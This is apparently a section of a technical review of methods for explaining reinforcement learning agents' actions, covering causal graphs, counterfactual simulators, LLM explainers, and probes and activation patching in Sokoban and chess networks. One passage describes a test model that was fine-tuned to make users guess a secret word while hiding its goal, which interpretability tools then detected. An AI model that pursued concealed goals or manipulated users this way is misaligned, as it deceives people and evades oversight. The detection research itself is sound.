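Participants did significantly better with the causal graph than with the list of variables (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006). Counting only correct answers, they got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right with the causal graph and 4.2 without explanations. They also found the causal explanations more satisfying than the lists of variables, but trust did not differ significantly.

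Part of the benefit may have come from learning how the game works. Someone who learns that barracks require supply depots can better predict what a competent player will do, even without knowing how this agent makes decisions. Self-rated experience with StarCraft II did not correlate significantly with the scores, which is slight evidence against this explanation, although the simplified game differed from the one people normally play.

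Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that needing the graph in advance is a weakness, but argue that people can specify the direction of causes more easily than the exact equations, and can check their assumptions against data. This is reasonable for a familiar game with nine variables. But if the person drawing the graph leaves out an arrow, every explanation that depends on it will be missing too.

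### Learning the graph

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learned the graph from recorded transitions instead. Their method considers each variable u_i at the present step and each variable v_j at the next. It draws an arrow if u_i still carries information about v_j once all the other present variables, u_{−i}, are known:

$$u_i \to v_j \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

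The order of the steps determines the direction of each arrow. But the method needs variation in the data. If the key and the door are always on the same side, neither position adds information once the other is known, so the method could leave out both.

Neural networks then learn how each variable depends on the variables with arrows into it, and how strong each dependence is under a particular action. To explain an action, the program uses this model and the agent's policy to simulate the next few steps. It connects the graphs for these steps and highlights every path from the action to a reward.

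In an environment built with misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the true causal dependencies. Learning a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0%, and using attention weights (the networks' estimates of how much each input matters) without a causal graph recovered 90.0%.

In Build-Marine, a small StarCraft II task, the agent earns a reward for every marine it produces. According to the causal chain, the agent built supply depots because they allow it to build barracks and support more marines. But the causal graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, even though workers collect the minerals that serve as money in the game. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing arrow to the agent building too few workers for the data to show the connection.

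In this experiment, the agent learned its policy from runs simulated by the causal model. If the missing arrow meant that the model contained no benefit from extra workers during training, the agent had little reason to build them. A graph that is wrong about the game can therefore still help explain an agent that learned from it.

Yu and colleagues also argue that using the same model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's "intention". This claim is too strong, because after training the policy turns states into actions without using the causal model, and the experiment does not test whether the policy itself represents the causal chain.

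Their Lunar Lander experiment lacks even this connection, because they fitted the causal model to an agent they had already trained. The graph showed no causes for whether the lander was at rest, which they attributed to a lack of suitable data. They nevertheless concluded that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the agent, which a lack of data can't establish.

### A causal graph of a strategy game

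Zhang and colleagues designed CausalXRL for games in which many units act at once. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds units and attacks the other. Experts choose variables that people can understand, such as the number of workers or barracks on each side. The method then estimates how each variable affects the change in every other variable.

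It uses Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees and estimates the uncertainty of the result. Let f be the predicted change in one variable, z the variable that might cause it, and x all the others. The estimated effect is

$$f(z=1,\,x) - f(z=0,\,x)$$

Numbers such as unit counts are scaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The method draws an arrow if the central 95% of the estimated effects are all positive or all negative. A global graph covers all the recorded games, while a local graph applies to a particular state and gives the size of each effect.

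In one state, the local graph linked the agent's barracks to its ranged units, and its ranged units to fewer enemy heavy units. The agent then built a ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy heavy unit. This outcome fits the graph, but a single example doesn't establish either causal link.

The method assumes that the chosen variables include everything that could confound an effect. Unit counts are unlikely to be enough, since the game also depends on the units' positions and health. For example, if the enemy is far away, the agent may have more time to build and suffer fewer losses. The graph could then contain an arrow between two counts that are related only through distance. Zhang and colleagues include the elapsed time in training to reduce such errors, but it can't replace the missing positions.

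Making the statistical test stricter also removes real causes. When the researchers raised the interval from 90% to their usual 95%, the global graph lost the arrows from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units and from the agent's base to its workers. Both arrows reflect rules of the game, in which barracks produce heavy units and bases produce workers. At 99%, the graph also lost the two arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units. Zhang and colleagues had interpreted a pair of such arrows in a local graph as a trade-off in the agent's production priorities, and that interpretation may therefore rest on a fragile result.

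To test whether local graphs reflect an agent's behaviour, they used the variables with arrows into the action to predict what the agent would do:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The test included only cases in which the graph had at least one arrow into the action, so it doesn't show how much of the agent's behaviour the graphs cover. It does address causes of the decision, because these arrows represent influences on the agent's choice. But an engineer who can run the policy can measure those influences by changing its inputs, instead of estimating them from recordings.

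Eight experienced players of strategy games also answered questions about what would happen next. They got 8 of 8 right with the local graphs and 4 of 8 in a comparison condition without them, where they could look at earlier states and feature attributions. The researchers call the study exploratory and warn that it was too small for firm statistical conclusions. One sample question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A player can answer that by understanding the battle, without knowing why the agent made any particular choice.

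The paper describes the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning. In the lay summary on the conference website, Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions". The experiments support the paper's more cautious description.

### A language model that questions a simulator

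*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the interventions, and tests it on simulated driving. TalkToAgent requires the user to specify the alternative action or policy, but an AXIS user can just ask, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"

AXIS first turns the recorded scene into text. The language model then chooses one of four queries: add a vehicle, remove one, make one follow a different manoeuvre, or look up what one was doing at a certain time. The simulator carries out the query and returns what happened and the effect on each part of the reward, such as progress or safety. The language model drafts an explanation from these results and chooses another query. After at most ten rounds, or earlier if it decides it has enough information,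 it writes a final answer.

In one example, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn, and vehicle 0 moves left. When the simulator removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When the simulator instead forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, safety and efficiency get worse.

These two queries provide different kinds of causal evidence. Removing vehicle 1 lets vehicle 0 keep following its policy, so the result shows that vehicle 1's presence affected the decision. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane overrides the policy, so the result shows only what would have happened after that action. AXIS can therefore study causes of the decision as well as causes in the environment, depending on which queries the language model chooses.

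The researchers used ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five involved ordinary driving, two had a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. As a baseline, the same language models explained each scene without using the simulator. Claude 3.5, acting as the evaluator, compared the explanations with one written by experts and scored their correctness from 1 to 5. It also used them to predict each vehicle's goal and next action. The first figure in each cell is for the language model alone and the second is for AXIS:

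| Language model | Correctness | Goal accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

Gyevnár and colleagues report a relative improvement in correctness of at least 7.7% for every model, although the scores in their table give about 7.2% for DeepSeek-R1. They also report a 23% relative improvement in goal prediction for four models. For GPT-4.1, goal accuracy rose by 14 percentage points. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 10 percentage points, so a change of that size in one model could be chance, but improvement in four of the five models is more persuasive.

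Without any explanation, the evaluator predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. With explanations from the language models alone, it predicted the goal correctly between 45% and 59% of the time, so the explanations helped little or not at all. This is some of the more direct evidence that a fluent explanation of a recorded scene may contain almost no useful information about an agent's goal.

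The gain in correctness is probably overstated. For each question, the researchers reported the AXIS explanation that scored best for correctness and user preference across all rounds. Picking the best of several attempts raises the average even if later rounds are no better than earlier ones. A user would receive the final explanation and would have no expert answer to help pick a better one. The prediction scores are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers didn't use them to choose the explanations.

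The language models' assumptions also limited what they found. In the irrational scenarios, they mostly assumed that every vehicle would drive sensibly and never used the simulator to test what would happen if one acted irrationally, so the simulator could not correct this mistake. When told that some vehicles might be hidden, they either failed to identify the hidden cause or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden.

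The simulated vehicles choose their actions with search algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search and aren't reinforcement learning agents with objectives hidden in a neural network. AXIS always gives the language model the parts of the reward, which is reasonable when a vehicle uses that reward to compare possible routes. For a trained agent such as the one in CoinRun, the same information could point to the wrong objective. AXIS could still run on a trained policy, but these experiments don't show how well it would recover that policy's aims.

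### Testing a suggested action

*Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) used a language model to find safer actions and then checked its suggestions with a model checker. The agent was a cleaning robot that had to manage its battery and avoid collisions. The checker calculated the exact probability of each kind of failure under the robot's policy and found the actions that led directly to a failure.

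GPT-4 Turbo received a description of the environment, the state and the action, then explained what had gone wrong and suggested an alternative. The researchers substituted the suggested actions into the policy and ran the checker again. The probability of running out of energy fell from 0.603 to 0.406. When they used the policy's second-ranked action instead, it rose to 0.660. On three other kinds of failure, the language model only matched this simpler approach.

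The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. Replacing the general description with one written specifically for the energy problem reduced the probability from 0.406 to 0.265. When the prompt contained formal code instead, the probability of idling at the wrong time rose from 0.023 to 0.050.

The checker can establish that a suggested action makes the robot safer, but it doesn't check the accompanying explanation. Gross and Spieker judged 44 explanations of energy failures by hand and considered about three quarters of them correct, meaning both the explanation and the suggested action were sensible. An explanation such as "the robot should have cleaned the dirty room before leaving" identifies a better action but doesn't explain why the policy chose to leave.

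The method also considers only the last action before a failure. If the robot needed to recharge ten steps earlier, changing its final action may not prevent the failure. To search further back, the method would have to compare combinations of actions, because changing an earlier action affects which states and choices come later.

### From consequences to reasons

Suppose the door agent, the key agent, and a third agent that has only learned to go east all pick up the key and then open the door. The same causal chain is true of all three, in which going east leads to the key and then to an open door. The earlier tests change the maze without changing the policies, so they can distinguish the agents. Removing the key identifies the agent that always goes east, and removing the door distinguishes the other two. But if every training maze had a door, the door agent might still go east when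 the door is removed because it never learned to do otherwise, and an engineer could mistake it for the key agent.

Some counterfactual states are less realistic than a maze without a door. In the StarCraft example, the explanation compares one supply depot with three while leaving other parts of the state unchanged, even though building two more depots would normally have taken time and money. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that interventions produce such combinations because they keep the background conditions the same and change the causal laws just enough to impose the new fact. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the laws and instead changes the earlier conditions to ones that could have produced the extra depots. The resulting state is more realistic, but it differs in more than the number of depots, so the effect of the extra depots is harder to isolate.

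The simulator can introduce errors too. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets an entire 20-step chain right only 82% of the time. The engineer can run the real policy with its weights frozen, so only the environment is approximate. In a driving simulation, the other drivers also need realistic policies. Otherwise, removing a car may not show how real drivers would respond.

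An operator deciding whether to override an action may need to know only its consequences. If going west would lose a reward of 10, the operator can make that decision without knowing whether the agent was pursuing the door or the key. Knowing which one it was pursuing matters when the operator wants to predict what the agent will do in a new maze.

Even if removing the door reliably makes an agent turn west, the agent may be responding to the door's colour or shape rather than to the reward behind it. The engineer can test this with a painted door that doesn't open, or a plain wall that does. They would also need to change the internal activations of the agent's network to find out what it represents when the agent turns.

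## Finding the causes of an action inside the agent's network

An engineer who has the agent's weights can experiment on the network as well as on the maze. To turn a state into an action, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The engineer can read and overwrite any of them during a run. If the door agent turns east because its network represents a route to the door, the activations should encode that route, and erasing it should change the agent's action.

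### Why reading the activations is not enough

The usual tool for finding such a route is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something about the agent from its activations. Most probes are linear. If **g** is the list of activations, the probe gives each possible answer k a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. The weights w_k are all that it learns. To look for a plan, researchers run the agent, record its activations, and label each record with what the agent did later. A probe might then predict, from the activations at the junction, that the agent will open the door on its fifth action.

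The probe may have computed this from a description of the maze that the network merely passes along. To check, researchers train a second probe of the same kind on the raw observation, or on a network with random weights. If the second probe does equally well, the first probe's success is no evidence of what the agent learned.

Information that the network computes may have no effect on the action. Suppose the network computes h₁, which is 1 when there is a key to the east, and h₂, which is 1 when there is a clear route to the door. Its score for going east is 3h₁, and its score for going west is always 1. In every training maze the key and the route occur together, so a probe that reads h₂ perfectly predicts whether the agent will reach the door. When both values are 1, setting h₂ to 0 doesn't change the action, because the score for east is still 3. Setting h₁ to 0 lowers that score to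 0, so the agent goes west.

To test whether a representation causes an action, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the agent's behavior changes in the particular way the hypothesis predicts. The change must match the prediction because a large enough disturbance anywhere in a network can alter its output.

### A plan in a box-pushing agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to an agent that plays the puzzle Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. Its network is a DRC (Guez and colleagues, 2019) with three layers that each run three times before every move. Each layer keeps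 32 main activations for every square of the board. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, using two concepts: the direction from which it will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The label is "never" if the agent won't do so again before the episode ends. Because the labels depend on everything the agent does in the rest of the episode, which can last up to about 120 steps, the plan they looked for extends to the end of the level.

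A probe given only the 32 activations at one square predicted both concepts well. For box pushes in the second layer, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both misses and false alarms) was between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. A probe given the raw contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This is a weak comparison because one square contains little information about the rest of the board, but with a 3 × 3 patch the raw contents still gave only about 0.4, compared with about 0.93 for the activations.

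The decoded plans, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also changed as the network ran. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box through a corridor where it couldn't have got behind the box, then switched to a longer route.

The plans improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for a few steps before its first move. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that leads to another box. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was ten and three when it was fourteen. We would expect this pattern if the agent had to search backward from the far end of the corridor.

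To intervene, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for a chosen answer k to the activations at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. Inside its network, they added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for one arrow at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size instead.

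| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, so the probe's success rates would be misleading without this control. The probe still outperformed random vectors by a wide margin for the agent's route in every layer, and for the box's route in the last two layers.

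One arrow was enough to start the agent on the long route, and it completed the rest without more arrows. But the researchers also renewed the "never" marks at every step, and leaving them out lowered the success rate, especially for the agent's own route. A separate test makes it less likely that the interventions worked simply by disrupting the agent. Without time to wait, the agent failed all 200 levels in another set, but adding arrows for the correct plan let it solve levels without waiting.

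Probes for the agent's box plan were most accurate in layer 2, but interventions on the plan worked best in layer 3. In a nine-layer version of the agent, changing the box plan worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suspect that several layers represent this plan accurately, but only layer 6 can alter it. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have led to a less effective intervention.

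### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found a plan in a network of the same type. The plan predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and had a causal effect on them. They also found that the agent sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and that training encourages this pacing. An explainer given only one step of the cycle is unlikely to explain it correctly, because it will look for a reason on the board, when the step serves to delay the next decision.

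In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of that network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square, and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some of these channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, while other, long-term channels cover steps 10 to 50. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one.

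When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. The larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%.

They also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 steps:

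| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action only | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Channels for the agent's movements | 53.2% |
| Probe for the agent's movements | 20.7% |

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive the agent. The channels for the agent's own movements scored lower because they matter only when it isn't pushing a box. The top row shows why a high score on this test isn't by itself evidence of a plan. Overwriting a number just before the output will nearly always change the action, whether or not the network contains a plan. Bush and colleagues' test is more demanding in this respect because it requires the agent to follow a whole new route.

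The network's weights show how the plan forms. Some weights draw short stretches of path outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and others extend each stretch one square at a time. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the other. To test the erasing mechanism, the researchers made the negative numbers positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels.

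Training penalizes the agent 0.1 for every step, and it usually takes the shortest path, but its plan channels don't represent length. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects first, and the network settles on it. The explanation "It took this route because it was shorter" would therefore fit most levels but leave out this mechanism.

To separate length from speed, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with all but two squares of each route already drawn. The agent took the longer route. When the long route had three squares left to draw and the short one had two, it took the short one. This is a single constructed level, but a preference for shorter routes can't explain why the agent took the longer one in the first test.

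Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal search. Their evidence is stronger for the search than for the goal. The targets are the only thing worth aiming for in Sokoban, so the researchers never had to distinguish two objectives that lead to the same actions. Decoding the plan could help distinguish the door agent from the key agent at the junction. The door agent's plan might run past the key to the door, while the key agent's plan might stop at the key. An engineer could then erase the part of the plan beyond the key and see which agent still goes east. If the key agent happens to walk to the door afterwards, its plan might include the door too, and the engineer could tell the two apart only by erasing that part.

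### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-known earlier case is chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They switched off the search and examined only the network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. (This version learned by imitating the search results of an earlier one, so reinforcement learning shaped it only indirectly.)

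To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, the researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve. They also removed those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In each remaining puzzle, the best line of play has at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply.

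Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela's output changed a lot, the replaced activations had held information that the output depended on.

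Leela keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could look for the third move at the square where the piece would land. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the squares with no obvious role lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting a single connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5.

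A probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The choice of puzzles made this easier, since each has one best line and Leela had already found its first move. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

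An agent can look ahead without the result deciding its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An explainer that read the represented line of play perfectly would still give the wrong reason for such a move.

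### Language models that read activations

A probe answers only one fixed question, so some researchers have trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer any question about them in plain words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt called this approach LatentQA. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. A separate language model writes the question, the answer and a prompt that should put a certain property, such as a goal or a persona, into the activations of the model under study. The researchers give the model under study this prompt and record its activations. They then train the model that will answer questions to produce the written answer from the activations and the question.

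Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on LatentQA's questions plus classification tasks and an exercise in predicting the text around the point where the activations came from. More varied training consistently improved the results. They tested the readers on problems very different from the training data, including some in which they had planted a hidden answer. In one, they fine-tuned a model to get the user to guess a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The reader identified both the word and the model's goal.

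Researchers who plant a known goal in a model can check whether an activation reader identifies it correctly. But the reader can be correct without using anything the model computed about its goal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a reader can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. It proposes better conversational training data, activations from several layers and positions, and text produced by the model under study, but presents these as only a partial remedy.

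A reader for the agent at the junction could take the same shortcut. It could recover the positions of the coin and the key from the activations, then infer a reason from those positions and the agent's next move, east. This would be another state-to-action explanation, although it would appear to describe the agent's internal computation. Comparing the door agent with the key agent can test for this. They have different objectives but see the same maze and take the same first step, so a reader that gives both the same objective is probably inferring it from the maze.

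LatentQA and activation oracles were designed for language models, and their results don't show whether the approach works on an agent that isn't a language model. An activation oracle is itself a fine-tuned language model, so it reads activations from the same kind of network as itself. It would have no prior exposure to the activations of a Sokoban network. Training data for questions about future moves would be easy to collect, because researchers can run the agent and record its moves, as Bush and colleagues did for their probes. Data for questions about objectives would be harder to collect, because the right answers would have to come from agents whose objectives researchers already know. The model trained on those answers would then have to generalise to agents whose objectives nobody knows.

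### When there may be no plan to find

A probe can detect only what researchers thought to test for. Bush and colleagues also tested whether their agent represents its plan as a list of upcoming actions, up to ten steps ahead. Probes predicted these actions only slightly better from the agent's activations than from the raw board. If the researchers had tested only this, they might have concluded that the agent has no plan.

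Bush and colleagues had this difficulty in a small version of Pac-Man. The concepts from Sokoban mostly failed, and the probes improved only when limited to the next 16 steps. The agent seemed to plan towards a nearby pill or ghost rather than a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers suspect that their concepts merely correlate with the ones the agent uses.

Sokoban also suits these methods unusually well because the board is a grid, the network's activations have the same layout, and the rules are local. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary type of network that plays the same game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Even in Sokoban, decoded plans often contain mistakes, mostly about how the agent will walk when it isn't pushing a box, and 21 of the 96 channels that Taufeeque and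 colleagues inspected have no clear meaning.

Other agents may have no plan at all and still act as if they had one. Suppose the agent at the junction learns a table of action values, and after each step replaces the value of its last action with

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. All the values start at 0. The first time the agent wanders to the door, only the action that opens it gains value, 10. On the next such run, the action before it becomes worth 10 × 0.9 = 9. The value moves back one step per run, through 8.1 and 7.29, and on the fifth run it reaches the junction, where going east becomes worth 6.561.

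From then on, the agent walks away from the coin every time, as a planner would. But at the junction, it only looks up two numbers and picks the larger. No representation of the door affects the choice, so a probe has nothing about the door to find and an intervention has nothing to erase.

A sudden change to the maze can show whether an agent plans or follows a fixed table. If someone walls off the door, an agent with a fixed table keeps going east until further training lowers the value of that move. An agent that plans should react as soon as it sees the wall. Bush and colleagues published five examples in which they blocked their agent's planned route after its first step, and it found a new one each time. In five other published examples, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the agent noticed in three. These examples are illustrations and don't establish a success rate, but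 they suggest that the agent can revise its plan and sometimes doesn't.

The agent with the table went east because runs that continued to the door were rewarded in training, not because it planned to open the door. This explanation also covers the long-term outcome, but the evidence for it is in the training history, not in the state or the activations at the junction.

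## Measuring how a present action depends on later ones

An agent that goes east to open the door loses its reason to go east if it can never open the door. A researcher can therefore remove the later action, recompute the policy, and measure how much less likely the earlier action becomes. *Strategically-Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Raedler and colleagues, 2026) calls this drop a strategic link score. Calculating it requires neither a language model nor access to the agent's activations.

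### Barring a later action

Call the earlier action a, taken in state s, the set-up, and the later action a′, taken in state s′, the pay-off. The score is

$$\text{link}\big((s,a)\to(s',a')\big) = \pi(a\mid s) - \pi_{\text{barred}}(a\mid s)$$

The first term is the probability of the set-up under the ordinary policy. The second is its probability under the policy that the same planner produces when it is barred from ever taking the pay-off. A score of 0 means that the set-up is equally likely under both policies, and a score of 1 means that the agent always takes it under the ordinary policy and never takes it under the other. The score is negative if barring the pay-off makes the set-up more likely.

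In the preprint of the paper, the planner is soft value iteration. It works back from later states to find the value of every action, then gives each action a probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

where β sets how decisively the agent prefers better actions. To explain a run through a maze, the researchers follow the agent's most likely path, set the reward for one decision on it to minus infinity, and plan again. The difference between the two policies gives the links from the other decisions to the barred one.

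In these mazes, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a target, and keys unlock shortcuts. When each of two keys opened its own shortcut, picking up a key was linked to its own door but not to the other key or door. When a single shortcut needed both keys, the two pick-ups were linked to each other, since one key alone was useless. The agent collects two keys in both mazes, so its path alone would not show whether one key was useful only with the other.

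### The score at the junction

The figures here are an illustration and don't come from the paper. They apply the definition to the door agent and the key agent, which earn 10 at the door and 2 at the key respectively, and make the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its return, so β is 1. For the door agent, going east is worth 6.561 and the coin 1:

$$\pi(\text{east}) = \frac{e^{6.561}}{e^{6.561}+e^{1}} = 0.996, \qquad \pi_{\text{barred}}(\text{east}) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{1}} = 0.269$$

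The link from going east to opening the door is 0.996 − 0.269 = 0.727. For the key agent, going east is worth 1.8 whether or not it can open the door, so its probability of going east stays at 0.690 and the link is 0. The links differ even though the two agents take the same steps up to the key.

The preprint's mazes use a β of 100, which would make the two scores almost exactly 1 and 0. The illustration leaves out that soft value iteration also lets the agent stray on later steps, but this would hardly matter with β this high.

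A score depends on the agent's alternatives as well as on how much it needs the pay-off. If there were no coin, an agent barred from the door would have no reason to prefer either direction, so its probability of going east would fall only to 0.5. The link would then be about 0.5, however large β was. If the maze had a second door worth 10 at the same distance, barring either door alone would give a link of 0, even though the agent goes east only for the doors. The preprint acknowledges that when one action prepares for either of two others, barring them one at a time doesn't reveal the full relationship.

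Potential-based shaping, on the other hand, leaves the score unchanged, because the score measures what the plan depends on and shaping doesn't change that. Under the shaped reward from earlier, which rewards getting the key and penalizes carrying it, going east is still worth 6.561 when the agent can open the door and 0 when it can't, so the link is again 0.727.

### Advice and traffic

This helps when a researcher has recordings of an agent but not its reward. In a further experiment, the researchers inferred a reward from 10,000 recorded runs and calculated the links from it. The scores became more accurate as the recorded behaviour became more varied. When the agents acted almost at random, the inferred rewards were poor but the scores remained accurate, because the method only had to detect that no decision depended on any other. The conditions were favourable, though, because the method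 was given a model of the environment and assumed the same kind of planner, with the same β, that had produced the runs. Without such an assumption about the planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies in full.

Links between actions also matter to someone taking advice. In a set of 100 random environments, the agent moves along a line of 10 nodes and can use shortcuts, each of which requires certain preparations. Each preparation costs 0.1. Once the agent has made all the preparations a shortcut needs, each one reduces the cost of the journey by 0.2. If a shortcut needs two preparations, the agent gains 0.2 overall by making both but loses 0.1 by making only one.

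The researchers compared three ways of recommending preparations to an agent that made none by itself:

- When the agent could pick any of them, its worst-case performance tended to be lower than if it had ignored the advice.
- When it had to accept all or none, it never did worse, but it gained much only if it was willing to make many changes.
- When the advice grouped preparations by their links, the agent never did worse and could gain from a few changes.

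The agent here can make five preparations in any order, so each starts with a probability of only 0.2, which can fall by at most 0.2. Because the score for a link between two preparations therefore cannot exceed 0.2, the researchers counted any score above 0.1 as a link. A score of 0.2 does not indicate a weak dependence.

The last experiment used a traffic simulator in which drivers could leave a main road for a highway at any of ten junctions. No single planner controls the traffic, so the researchers closed the main road after the last junction and let the simulated drivers adapt. The share who stayed on the main road fell by 25 percentage points at the ninth junction, and much less at earlier ones. If all the drivers had cooperated, the best response would have been to leave at the first junction. The score at that junction was negative because some drivers had been leaving there to avoid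 congestion, and fewer did so once the closure had reduced it.

Hüyük and colleagues have since applied the scores to chess, and to simulations of healthcare and crisis negotiation.

### Planning again or keeping the policy

"The door is unavailable" can mean two things. In the maze experiments, the planner starts afresh and takes the new constraint into account. Alternatively, an engineer could keep the trained network as it is, show it a maze with the door walled off, and read its action probabilities. For agents that look up action values stored during training, the results at the junction would be:

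| Probability of going east | Door available | Door barred, new plan | Door barred, same stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door agent | 0.996 | 0.269 | 0.996 |
| Key agent | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 |

With a new plan, the door agent's link is 0.727. With the stored values, both agents' links are 0, because neither has learned anything about a maze with a barred door. A network that plans as it runs, as the Sokoban agent seems to, could produce a link closer to the one from the new plan. It could also misread the altered maze, in which case a link of 0 would reflect a failure to generalise.

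If the agent's weights will stay frozen and someone is about to lock the door, only the second method predicts what the agent will do. The first method is more useful if the agent will continue to learn, or if the engineer wants to know why training favoured the step east.

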